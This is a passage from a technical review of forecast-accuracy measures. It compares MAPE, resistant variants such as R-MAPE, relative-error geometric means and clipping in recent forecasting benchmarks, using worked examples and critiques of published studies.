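Larger studies suggest that such reversals seldom matter. Rayer (2007), in *Population forecast accuracy*, compared the MAPE with the median APE and an M-estimator for many extrapolation methods, using a century of data from US counties. The MAPE was higher, by about 30 to 40% in most cases according to Swanson and colleagues. But Rayer found no case where another measure would have fundamentally changed the evaluation, except for rare ones where extreme outliers made the MAPE meaningless. When the measures did disagree, the robust ones weren't always clearly more correct.

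### R-MAPE and the case for it

Montaño Moreno, Palmer Pol and colleagues (2013), in *Using the R-MAPE index as a resistant measure of forecast accuracy*, returned to M-estimation with the resistant MAPE, or R-MAPE, which is the Huber M-estimator of the APEs. With the customary settings, R-MAPE is 6.75% for the ten APEs. They considered MAPE-R too complex because it requires skill in statistical modelling. That criticism applies mainly to the older, regression-based version of MAPE-R, although users of the newer formula still have to search for the exponent.

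Montaño Moreno and colleagues support R-MAPE by comparing the robustness of several averages. Most of their claims are correct, some only under conditions that they leave out:

| Claim about Huber's estimator | Check |
|---|---|
| One extreme value has only limited influence | Correct |
| It has the highest possible breakdown point | Correct if the scale is the MAD, but one bad value can ruin it if the scale is the standard deviation |
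| Unlike a trimmed mean, it can leave one end of the data unchanged | Correct for equal trimming, but an evaluator can also trim only the top |
| Hampel's redescending estimator is less efficient | Depends on the constants, since both can reach 95% efficiency on normal data |
| Outliers do not influence it | Incorrect, because it limits their influence without removing it |

The paper contradicts the last claim itself, stating elsewhere that R-MAPE includes information from outliers but stops them from dominating.

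A more serious gap in the argument is that robustness doesn't determine which quantity an average should estimate. Montaño Moreno and colleagues advise against the mean for asymmetric data and propose R-MAPE because of skewness, but Huber's optimality result also assumes symmetry.

The paper states neither the tuning constant nor the scale, so other evaluators can't be sure of reproducing its figures. Suppose the APEs are exponential with a mean of 10% and the tuning constant is 1.5. The R-MAPE is then 8.5% if the evaluator multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, and 7.8% if not. Two published R-MAPEs can therefore differ by almost a tenth even if the errors have the same distribution.

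### The Balearic electricity study

Montaño Moreno and colleagues tested R-MAPE on monthly electricity consumption in the Balearic Islands from January 1983 to April 2003. They compared four kinds of neural network with an ARIMA model, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. They developed the models on data through 1999 and measured the errors on the remaining 40 months.

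| Model | MAPE | R-MAPE | Median APE | MAPE ÷ median | Skewness (95% interval) | Largest APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.74 | 3.64 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.07 to 2.92 | 19.15 |
| Recurrent network | 8.10 | 7.10 | 6.11 | 1.32 | 0.24 to 1.78 | 24.46 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.45 | 7.35 | 7.22 | 1.17 | 0.34 to 1.88 | 27.12 |
| Radial basis function network | 10.01 | 8.93 | 8.24 | 1.21 | 0.16 to 1.70 | 32.04 |
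| Generalised regression network | 10.17 | 9.53 | 9.49 | 1.07 | 0.23 to 1.77 | 35.20 |

R-MAPE is lower than the MAPE for every model, by between 6% (generalised regression network) and 23% (ARIMA). Montaño Moreno and colleagues conclude that the MAPE overstates the population parameter. At one point they call a sample's MAPE "an overstatement of the corresponding population mean", which is wrong in general because the sample mean is unbiased. Their evidence is the ratio of the MAPE to the median, and they acknowledge in the discussion that the median was their reference. The table therefore shows that the mean exceeds the median in five skewed samples, as expected.

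They also report that the overstatement tends to grow with skewness. ARIMA has the greatest skewness and the highest ratio, but the recurrent and generalised regression networks have ratios of 1.32 and 1.07 despite almost identical skewness intervals. With only 40 errors per model, the median is uncertain, which may explain some of the difference.

Extreme errors account for less of the gap between the MAPE and the R-MAPE than the paper suggests. ARIMA's largest error contributes about 10% of the sum of its errors. Without it, the MAPE would fall from 4.74 to 4.37, only a third of the way to the R-MAPE of 3.64. The rest of the gap comes from smaller errors in the upper tail.

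The models rank in the same order by MAPE, R-MAPE, median error and largest error. ARIMA's lead over the next-best model, the recurrent network, is wider by R-MAPE, with the network's error almost twice ARIMA's, compared with 1.7 times by MAPE.

### Accuracy classes made for the MAPE

R-MAPE changes how Montaño Moreno and colleagues describe the forecasts. They use C. D. Lewis's 1982 scale for industrial and business data, on which a MAPE below 10% is highly accurate, 10 to 20% is good, 20 to 50% is reasonable and above 50% is inaccurate. The radial basis function and generalised regression networks have MAPEs of 10.01% and 10.17%, which makes them "good", but all five models are "highly accurate" when judged by R-MAPE.

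The two networks moved up a class only because Montaño Moreno and colleagues applied Lewis's cut-offs for the MAPE to R-MAPE, which gives lower values for the same errors. The ten APEs would move even further, from the border between "good" and "reasonable" to "highly accurate". A fair scale for R-MAPE would need lower cut-offs, but no single conversion is right, because R-MAPE ranges from 77% to 94% of the MAPE in the Balearic data, depending on the model.

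Lewis's classes are a rough guide even for the MAPE. *Predicting the frequency of positive laboratory submissions*, a study of tests for a pig disease in Ontario, still used them in December 2025 while noting that no universal standard exists. The MAPE to expect also depends on how hard the task is. *Electricity forecasting on the individual household level enhanced based on activity patterns* (Gajowniczek and Ząbkowski, 2017) reports that MAPEs for electricity demand are typically 1 to 2% for whole power systems, but 20 to 100% or more for single households.

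### Later uses and a variant

Gajowniczek and Ząbkowski also used R-MAPE themselves, to evaluate hourly forecasts for a house near Vancouver. They give their settings, a tuning constant of 1.5 and the MAD, with no factor of 1.4826 in the formula. They tested ten methods on 14 days of data, six of which appear here:

| Method | MAPE | R-MAPE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 26.78% | 25.26% | 0.23 |
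| Nearest neighbours | 30.27% | 28.89% | 0.22 |
| Neural network | 30.28% | 28.14% | 0.21 |
| Random forest | 32.57% | 29.74% | 0.22 |
| Naive forecast | 37.69% | 29.78% | 0.44 |
| ARIMA | 41.14% | 39.39% | 0.26 |

The naive forecast repeats the consumption from the same hour of the previous day. It ranks seventh of the ten methods by MAPE but fifth by R-MAPE, where it scores nearly the same as the random forest despite having twice the mean squared error. It also had the second-highest share of forecasts that Gajowniczek and Ząbkowski counted as correct, mostly those within 15% of the actual value. The naive forecast is therefore often close but sometimes badly wrong, and R-MAPE gives less weight to its large errors. Unlike in the Balearic study, the choice of average affects the ranking here.

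They take a small gap between the two measures as a sign that a model makes few very large errors. By that reasoning, the naive forecast's gap of eight percentage points suggests that it makes more of them.

Levenbach (2018), in *Forecasting*, recommends another M-estimated average, the Typical APE, to supply-chain planners. It starts from the median, applies one round of Huber weights and then one or two rounds of the stricter bisquare weights. For the ten APEs, with the constants used earlier, the estimate starts at the median of 6.5, rises to 6.72 after the Huber round, and falls to 6.21 and then 6.15 after the two bisquare rounds, almost the same as the full bisquare estimate of 6.14.

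Levenbach still wants planners to investigate outliers, and uses the resistant average to detect them, much as Tukey had proposed. If the resistant and ordinary averages are close, planners should report the ordinary one. If they differ, planners should look for unusual APEs and ask people who know the business about causes such as stockouts, weather or strikes.

R-MAPE has not become a standard measure. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) includes it in a survey, but applications from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Population forecasters still use the plain MAPE. For example, *Navigating Demographic Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to evaluate projections for Swedish municipalities.

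### Reporting large errors separately

Swanson and colleagues anticipate the objection that large errors ought to raise the average. They reply that a measure of central tendency shouldn't be the only criterion, and that evaluators can and should examine large errors separately. They also worry that averages dominated by a few outliers reinforce a belief that demographic forecasts are inaccurate.

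This is a good defence of resistant averages as long as readers see the large errors, but many will see only the headline figure. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) counts insensitivity to large errors as a disadvantage of the median APE, and finds similar weaknesses in the 90th percentile, which some demographers also report.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of how much a summary can leave out. Model A misses by 2 in all 100 cases, while model B misses by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the other five. Their mean absolute errors are almost equal, at 2 and 1.975, but the median is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. The 90th percentile for B is also 0.5, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the five large misses. Huber's estimator doesn't help either, because most of B's errors are equal, which makes the MAD zero.

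Reporting large errors separately therefore requires a figure that is sensitive to them, such as the ordinary mean or a list of the worst cases. Montaño Moreno and colleagues report both the MAPE and the largest error alongside R-MAPE. Using more than one measure can be informative when the results conflict. Davydenko and Fildes cite several studies in which people's adjustments to statistical forecasts improved the MdAPE but worsened the MAPE. In such cases the typical error fell while some large errors probably grew, and neither measure alone would have shown both changes.

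### Faults that remain

Resistant versions of the MAPE average the percentage errors differently but calculate each one in the same way, so actual values of zero remain a problem. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on eight kinds of simulated series. Every series of one kind, intermittent demand, contained a zero, so its MAPE was undefined.

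In principle, Huber's estimator can absorb some infinite APEs, because it caps their deviations. This stops working once half the errors are infinite, as they can be for a slow-moving product. If the forecast and the actual value are both zero, the APE is 0/0, which is undefined and cannot be capped. The SMAPE does not help either. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, notes that it always equals 2 (or 200%) when the actual value is zero. Forecasts of 1 and 1,000 for a month without sales would get the same score.

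The other fault is that the MAPE rewards low forecasts, because only forecasts that are too high can miss by more than 100%. SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011) illustrates the effect with a forecaster who must predict the roll of a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 2 gives the lowest MAPE:

| Constant forecast | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 3.5 | 71% |
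| 4 | 81% |

With a forecast of 3.5, a roll of 1 produces an error of 250%, which contributes 42 of the 71 percentage points. With a forecast of 2, the same roll produces an error of 100%. A company whose forecasters minimise the MAPE may therefore forecast too low and run short of stock.

Limiting the largest percentage errors weakens this incentive but doesn't generally remove it. Suppose demand is lognormal with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a mean of 113. A forecast of 78 minimises the MAPE, and a forecast of 95 minimises the median APE. So even the median APE, which uses the most resistant average, is lowest for a forecast below both the mean and the median of demand.

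Tofallis shows in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that choosing methods by their MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low. In *Foundation or Formula?*, the MAPE ranked a seasonal naive forecast first on one kind of series. The mean absolute scaled error, which divides errors by the average error of a naive forecast on past data, favoured an ARIMA model for all but the shortest series. The paper attributes the difference to the MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts.

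It is less certain whether the incentive affects human forecasters. The practitioners' journal Foresight noted in 2025 that the asymmetry, which Armstrong had pointed out forty years earlier, might encourage them to forecast low. Bower (2025), in *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry*, argues that other factors influence their behaviour much more. That may well be true of people, who are also held responsible when stock runs out, but software that selects or fits a model by minimising the MAPE takes no account of the shortages a low forecast can cause.

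## Limiting error ratios on a logarithmic scale

Resistant versions of the MAPE still divide every error by the actual value, whereas relative errors divide it by a benchmark's error. Relative errors can also be extreme, but their logarithms are usually far less skewed than APEs, so trimming or capping the logarithms causes less bias.

The evaluator takes the logarithm of each ratio, averages the logarithms and converts the result back by exponentiation. Without any limits, this gives the geometric mean of the ratios. (MAPE-R follows the same plan, but with a transformation that depends on the data.)

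### Why logarithms make ratios more symmetric

A ratio of 1/2 means a method had half the benchmark's error, and a ratio of 2 means it had twice the error. On the ordinary scale, 1/2 is 0.5 below 1, while 2 is 1 above it. Their natural logarithms are −0.69 and +0.69, which sum to zero, so the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.

The arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 1.25, which suggests the benchmark is better. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 1/2 and their mean is still 1.25, so each method appears 25% worse than the other. Swapping the roles inverts the geometric mean, so the ranking stays the same. Davydenko and Fildes show that the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) has the arithmetic mean's flaw, because averaging it over many series amounts to taking an arithmetic mean of MAE ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts in each series.

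The swap also explains why the logarithms tend to be symmetric. Suppose two methods are equally accurate, with independent exponential errors that have the same mean. Every ratio is then as likely as its reciprocal, so the logarithms are symmetric around zero. The ratios themselves are so skewed that their mean is infinite. In large samples, the averages approach the following values, where the correct answer is 1:

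| Average | Of the ratios | Of the logarithms, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Infinite | 1.00 |
| 5% trimmed | 2.27 | 1.00 |
| 10% trimmed | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making one method's errors 20% larger would add the same amount to every logarithm. The logarithms would still be symmetric, and every average in the last column would be 1.20.

This works only if the two methods' errors have similarly shaped distributions. If the benchmark's error is always 1 and the method's errors are exponential with a mean of 1, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.56, and trimming 10% at each end raises it to 0.63, which is 13% too high. Trimming the same errors on the ordinary scale made the mean 17% too low. The bias changes direction because the logarithm of a tiny error is a large negative number, which puts the longer tail on the left. In practice the shapes are often similar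 enough. In the sales data that Davydenko and Fildes studied, the logarithms of the relative errors were roughly symmetric.

### Limits of 0.01 and 10

Armstrong and Collopy use the relative absolute error (RAE), which divides a method's absolute error by that of the random walk. They Winsorise it with fixed limits, replacing values below 0.01 with 0.01 and values above 10 with 10. Without these limits, a single perfect random walk forecast would make the geometric mean infinite, and a single perfect forecast by the method would make it zero.

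They counted how many RAEs lay beyond the limits in their annual and quarterly series:

| Forecasts | Below 0.01 | Above 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 1 year ahead | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Annual, 6 years ahead | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Annual, whole horizon | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | 0.8% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Quarterly, 8 quarters ahead | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Quarterly, whole horizon | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

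For the whole-horizon rows, Armstrong and Collopy summed the absolute errors over all periods before dividing. A sum of several absolute errors is rarely close to zero, so few of these ratios are extreme.

On the logarithmic scale, the lower limit is twice as far from zero as the upper limit, since the logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6 and that of 10 is 2.3. In the example of two equally accurate methods, 9.1% of ratios exceed 10 and 1.0% fall below 0.01. The larger share of high values in the table is therefore not evidence that the methods did much worse than the random walk more often than they did much better.

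Uneven limits can also make each of two methods look better than the other. If a method's error is 50 times the random walk's in one series and a fiftieth of it in another, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1. Armstrong and Collopy's limits reduce the 50 to 10 but leave the 0.02 unchanged, so the mean falls to 0.45. Swapping the two methods produces the same pair of ratios, so the mean is again 0.45. Limits that are reciprocals of each other, such as 0.1 and 10, avoid this.

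So few ratios fall beyond the limits that capping them probably has little practical effect. If 3.3% of ratios equalled 50, capping them at 10 would lower the geometric mean by about 5% but would not change the median RAE.

Armstrong and Collopy included the RAE in the stability test described earlier, which compared rankings of methods between small samples of series. GMRAE is the geometric mean of the Winsorised RAEs, and MdRAE is their median. Percent Better is the percentage of forecasts that beat the random walk.

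| Measure | Average agreement | Annual, 1 year ahead | Annual, 6 years ahead | Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | Quarterly, 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

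Percent Better gave the most stable rankings. It also limits ratios most severely, because it records only whether each one is below 1. For annual forecasts one year ahead, Armstrong and Collopy estimated how many series each of the other measures would need to match the statistical significance that Percent Better reached with 18 series. The GMRAE would need 18, the MdRAE 19, the MAPE 49, the MdAPE 55 and the RMSE 170.

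The averages overstate the case for the GMRAE and MdRAE. Both measures gave more stable rankings than the MAPE on annual series but less stable ones on quarterly series. Armstrong and Collopy Winsorised the RAEs in every summary, so their test can't show how much the limits helped.

Their recommendations also depend on other criteria. They prefer the GMRAE for tuning a method's parameters because it responds to small changes in accuracy, which often leave medians and Percent Better unchanged. For choosing between methods, they recommend the MdRAE when there are few series and the MdAPE when there are many.

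### Averaging within each series first

Davydenko and Fildes average the errors within each series before they take logarithms. Their measure, the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE), is

AvgRelMAE = exp[(*n*₁ ln *r*₁ + … + *n*ₘ ln *r*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₘ)]

where *m* is the number of series, *n*ᵢ is the number of forecasts in series *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the method's MAE in that series divided by the benchmark's. The calculation has three steps:

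1. For each series, divide the method's MAE by the benchmark's MAE over the same periods.
2. Multiply the logarithm of this ratio by the number of forecasts in the series.
3. Add up the results, divide by the total number of forecasts and exponentiate.

Three invented products illustrate it:

| Product | Forecasts | Benchmark's MAE | Method's MAE | Ratio *r* | *n* ln *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
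| A | 24 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | −5.36 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 15 | 1.50 | 4.87 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −5.55 |

The last column sums to −6.04. Dividing by 40 forecasts gives −0.151, and exp(−0.151) is 0.86. The method's MAE is therefore 14% lower than the benchmark's on average. The weighted arithmetic mean of the same ratios is 0.955, which makes the improvement look much smaller.

For the 5% trimmed form, the evaluator sorts the series by *n* ln *r*, drops the lowest and highest 5%, and repeats step 3 with the remaining series and their forecasts. Because the count rounds down, this drops 20 series at each end from a set of 412, and none from a set of fewer than 20. Davydenko and Fildes found that any trim between 2% and 10% gave reasonably good results, so the trim level matters less here than for the MAPE.

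Because the rule sorts series by *n* ln *r*, trimming removes those that contribute most to the total, which can include long series with unremarkable ratios. For example, a product with 36 forecasts and a ratio of 0.85 has an *n* ln *r* of −5.85, so it would be dropped before product C, whose ratio is 0.25.

AvgRelMAE handles individual errors of zero and months without sales. It fails only if the method or the benchmark makes no error in a whole series.

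### A study of managers' sales forecasts

Davydenko and Fildes tested the measure on the manufacturer's data mentioned earlier. The company supplies household and personal care products to large European retailers, and the data cover 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007. In each of the 6,882 cases, software produced a forecast of the next month's sales, which company staff could then adjust. They changed 4,779 forecasts (69%), raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. Davydenko and Fildes asked whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate.

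| Measure | Statistical forecast | Adjusted forecast | Effect of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.88% | 56.85% | Worse |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 34.51% | 37.22% | Worse |
| MdAPE | 24.98% | 19.98% | Better |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | Better |
| MAE ÷ mean sales | 0.36 | 0.37 | Slightly worse |
| MAE ÷ mean sales, 5% trimmed | 0.33 | 0.31 | Better |
| GMRAE | 1.00 | 0.86 | Better |
| GMRAE, 5% trimmed | 1.00 | 0.87 | Better |
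| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | Better |
| AvgRelMAE, 5% trimmed | 1.00 | 0.89 | Better |

The statistical forecast is the benchmark for the GMRAE and AvgRelMAE, so its own score on both is 1.

With percentage errors, the adjustments look harmful with no trimming or a 2% trim, but helpful by the median, which is the most heavily trimmed mean. The result must therefore reverse at some trim level in between, so an evaluator free to choose the level could reach either conclusion. Davydenko and Fildes trimmed only 2% because a 5% trim would have added substantial bias to such skewed data.

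The ratio of MAE to mean sales has the same problem. Dividing each product's MAE by its average sales avoids tiny denominators in single months, but the ratios are still skewed across products, and a 5% trim reverses the result. By contrast, trimming moves AvgRelMAE only from 0.90 to 0.89.

Separating upward and downward adjustments shows where the disagreement comes from:

| Measure | Raised forecasts, before and after | Lowered forecasts, before and after |
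|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.85% → 61.54% | 70.45% → 45.13% |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 30.98% → 40.56% | 48.71% → 30.12% |
| MdAPE | 25.48% → 20.65% | 23.90% → 17.27% |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
| MAE ÷ mean sales | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |
| AvgRelMAE, 5% trimmed | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.73 |

All the measures agree that lowering forecasts helped. They disagree about raising them, which the MAPE makes look disastrous and AvgRelMAE slightly useful.

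This is partly because raising a forecast tends to help when sales turn out high and hurt when they turn out low. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units in each of two months and a manager raises both forecasts to 150. If sales are 200 in the first month, the error falls from 100 to 50. If they are 50 in the second, it rises from 50 to 100. The total error is 150 units either way, but the MAPE rises from 75% to 112.5% because the second month's error is divided by a smaller sales figure. For lowered forecasts, the same effect exaggerates the improvement. In the company's data, the average rank correlation between the improvement from an adjustment and the month's sales was 0.47 for raised forecasts and −0.44 for lowered ones. Trimming the percentage errors doesn't correct this, since the effect is also present in months with ordinary errors.

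The success rate and AvgRelMAE lead to similar conclusions. Adjustments improved the forecast in 57% of cases overall, 53.5% when they raised it and 66% when they lowered it. In their 2016 chapter, Davydenko and Fildes also tested the logarithms of the MAE ratios against zero. The improvement was statistically significant for both upward and downward adjustments, but much more clearly for downward ones.

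The study makes a good case that AvgRelMAE is stable, but it doesn't establish that the adjustments saved the company money, because none of these measures adds up errors in units or in euros. Suppose adjustments raise the MAE of a large product from 1,000 to 1,100 units and cut that of a small product from 10 to 5. If both have the same number of forecasts, AvgRelMAE is 0.74, a 26% improvement by that measure, even though the sum of the two MAEs has risen by 9%. Armstrong and Collopy gave the same warning about relative errors, which treat a reduction from 40 to 20 as no more important than one from 10 to 5. They considered such measures typically inappropriate for managers' decisions.

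### When the geometric mean prefers a method that is no better

A geometric mean heavily rewards very small errors and puts relatively little weight on very large ones. Davydenko and Fildes illustrate this with two methods whose errors have the same variance. Method A's errors follow a heavy-tailed *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and method B's are normal with a variance of 3. The two are equally good under squared loss, but with B as the benchmark the GMRAE is 0.69, which makes A look 31% better.

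They then reduced B's variance to 2.5, so that B is better under squared loss. The table adds the ratio of the methods' expected absolute errors:

| Variance of B's errors | RMSE of A ÷ RMSE of B | MAE of A ÷ MAE of B | GMRAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Under absolute loss, A is better in both rows, but by less than the GMRAE indicates. The geometric mean can also rank a method higher when it is worse under absolute loss. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, one method missed by 4 units ten times, while the other missed by 2 units nine times and by 30 once. The second method's MAE is 20% higher, but its GMRAE relative to the first is 0.66.

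If the ten errors belong to one series, AvgRelMAE avoids this because it is the ratio of the two MAEs, 1.2. If they come from ten series with one forecast each, every MAE is a single absolute error and AvgRelMAE equals the GMRAE, 0.66. How well AvgRelMAE reflects absolute loss therefore depends on the number of forecasts per series.

Davydenko and Fildes found that the resulting bias was negligible with more than four forecasts per series. More may be necessary when the error distributions differ greatly. Take again a benchmark whose error is always 1 and a method with exponential errors averaging 1. Their expected MAEs are equal, so AvgRelMAE should be 1, but over many series it approaches the following values:

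| Forecasts per series | AvgRelMAE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.98 |

With five forecasts per series, the method appears 10% better than an equally accurate benchmark. That is as large as the improvement in the sales study, although the error distributions of real forecasting methods rarely differ this much in shape.

### Clipping in current benchmarks

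Recent benchmarks for forecasting models use geometric means of error ratios. Many of the models were trained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. The tasks cover very different subjects and scales, so the benchmarks' developers need a summary that no single task can dominate.

In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) assemble 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets. They divide each model's error on a task by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the previous season. They then clip the ratios, raising any below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering any above 100 to 100. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the clipped ratios, so a score of 0.3 means the model's error is on average 30% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Clipping limits the score to between −99 and 0.99.

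These limits are reciprocals of each other, unlike Armstrong and Collopy's. They are also wide, so the logarithm provides most of the protection. Suppose a model matches the baseline on 99 of 100 tasks and has 1,000 times the baseline's error on the last:

| Average of the 100 ratios | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.99 |
| Arithmetic mean, clipped at 100 | 1.99 |
| Geometric mean | 1.072 |
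| Geometric mean, clipped at 100 | 1.047 |
| Geometric mean, clipped at 10 | 1.023 |
| Geometric mean, 5% trimmed | 1.000 |

Taking the geometric mean reduces the effect of the failed task from a factor of 11 to 1.072, and clipping reduces it further to 1.047. Clipping matters much more if the baseline's error is zero, since the ratio is then infinite. It also matters more when many tasks have extreme ratios. Ten ratios of 1,000 would raise the geometric mean to 2.00 without clipping and to 1.58 with it.

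*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and limits. It tests whether models can predict how a system will respond to a planned change, such as a lower speed limit on a road. The baseline repeats the last observed value. With 37,665 tasks, clipping one ratio from 1,000 to 100 lowers the overall geometric mean by only 0.006%. Clipping about 160 such ratios would lower it by 1%.

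When a model produces no forecast, both benchmarks substitute the baseline's forecast or error, which gives a ratio of 1. A model that crashes on a task therefore scores better on it than one whose forecast is worse than the baseline's. This hardly affects the language models in WhatIf-Bench, which each failed on at most 16 tasks.

Very small errors need attention too. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025), in *This Time is Different*, introduced BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 series from the monitoring of computer systems. Many of these series stay constant for long periods, so a model can predict one perfectly. A single zero would reduce an ordinary geometric mean to zero. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues add 0.00001 to every value before taking the logarithm. (Their published formula adds the same amount again at the end, where a shifted geometric mean normally subtracts it, but the difference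 is negligible.)

Even with such a small shift, a perfect forecast still has a lot of influence. If a model matches the baseline on 99 of 100 tasks and makes no error on the last, the shifted geometric mean is 0.89. With a lower limit of 0.01, as in fev-bench, it would be 0.955. Any one forecast has far less effect in BOOM because the average covers thousands of results. The shift does not limit very large ratios. Cohen and colleagues address their most obvious cause, a naive error of zero, by moving the affected series into a separate group and averaging their absolute errors without dividing.

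### How clipping can make the baseline matter

Without clipping, the choice of baseline can't change a ranking based on geometric means. Dividing one model's geometric mean by another's cancels out the baseline's errors and gives the geometric mean of the ratios between the two models' own errors.

Clipping can prevent this cancellation, even with reciprocal limits. Shchur and colleagues note that the ranking is independent of the baseline only as long as every ratio stays within the limits. The next table compares two models on two tasks, using either baseline X or baseline Y and limits of 0.01 and 100:

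| | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Clipped geometric mean against X | Clipped geometric mean against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 100 | 2 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Baseline X | 1 | 1 | | |
| Baseline Y | 100 | 1 | | |

Against baseline X, the ratios on task 1 are 400 for model A and 100 for model B. Clipping makes them equal, so B gets no credit for having a quarter of A's error on task 1, and A ranks first because of task 2. Against baseline Y, no ratio reaches a limit and B ranks first. Comparing the models directly also favours B, since the geometric mean of the ratios of A's errors to B's is 1.4.

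Shchur and colleagues publish direct comparisons of this kind alongside the overall scores. They apply the same limits to the ratio between the two models' errors, so the baseline matters only where it replaces a failed forecast. To check whether a result depends on particular tasks, they draw 1,000 sets of 100 tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, and recalculate the comparison for each. If one model's lead depends on a few extreme tasks, it often shrinks or disappears in these samples.

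### Adding up errors before dividing

An evaluator can prevent many extreme ratios by adding up errors over time before dividing. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) does this in a live benchmark of next-day forecasts for European electricity markets. The benchmark has 24 series, covering prices, wind generation, solar generation and demand in six market zones. The baseline repeats the values from a week earlier. For each series, Genov and colleagues divide the model's total absolute error over all days by the baseline's total over the same days.

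They do this because the baseline is occasionally almost right on a calm day, and the ratio for that day would dominate an average of daily ratios. Four invented days show the effect:

| Day | Model's error | Baseline's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 120.5 | 0.66 |

The arithmetic mean of the daily ratios is 10.4, and even their geometric mean is 1.5, which would make the model look 50% worse than the baseline. The ratio of the totals is 0.66. Armstrong and Collopy's whole-horizon ratios also compare totals, as does AvgRelMAE within each series.

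Genov and colleagues then combine the ratios across series, using the geometric mean in their published tables and offering the median as an alternative. They write that the geometric mean penalises a model that fails on one series. It does so more than the median but less than the arithmetic mean. If a model has a ratio of 0.3 on 21 series and 30 on one, the median is 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.37 and the arithmetic mean is 1.65.

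Their results include a real case in which good scores outweighed a bad one. A regression model trained on two years of weather data had a ratio of 0.39 across all series in the first month of live results. Its ratios were 0.18 for wind and 0.27 for prices, but 1.51 for electricity demand, where it did much worse than repeating last week's values. The overall figure would badly mislead a grid operator who needs demand forecasts.

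Adding up errors before dividing removes the effect of tiny denominators but still gives large misses their full weight. If the four-day example had a fifth, stormy day with an error of 400 for the model and 200 for the baseline, the ratio of the totals would rise from 0.66 to 1.50. Clipping the daily ratios at 100 would leave that day's ratio of 2 unchanged, and a geometric mean would give it the same weight as any other doubling of the error.

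## The forecasts that robust scores reward

The comparisons so far have taken the forecasts as given. But forecasters who know how they will be scored can adjust their forecasts to suit, and software that fits a model by minimising a score does so automatically. Limiting the influence of extreme errors therefore also gives forecasters a reason to make different forecasts.

### Limiting the penalty or limiting the average

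An evaluator can limit the influence of extreme errors either when penalising each error or when averaging the penalties. The first approach uses a penalty such as Huber loss, which is smaller than squared error for large errors, and then takes a plain mean. The second keeps an ordinary penalty, such as absolute error, and averages the results with a trimmed mean or Huber's M-estimator. The two approaches are easy to confuse because Huber's formula can be used in either.

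To compare them, treat the ten standing values as absolute errors in units and set the cap in Huber's formula at 5.

| Calculation | Largest error 144 | Largest error 1,440 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2,116 | 207,403 |
| Mean Huber loss, cap 5 | 88.2 | 736 |
| Mean absolute error | 20 | 150 |
| Huber M-estimate of the absolute errors | 6.75 | 6.75 |

The mean Huber loss is no more resistant than the mean absolute error, since one bad value can make either arbitrarily large. Its advantage is in comparing two forecasts of the same outcome. Their Huber losses differ by at most the cap times the gap between the forecasts, however distant the outcome is. Suppose the forecasts are 20 and 21 and the cap is 5. If the outcome is 30, their squared errors differ by 19, and if it is 130, by 219. Their Huber losses differ by 5 in both cases.

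### Consistent scoring functions

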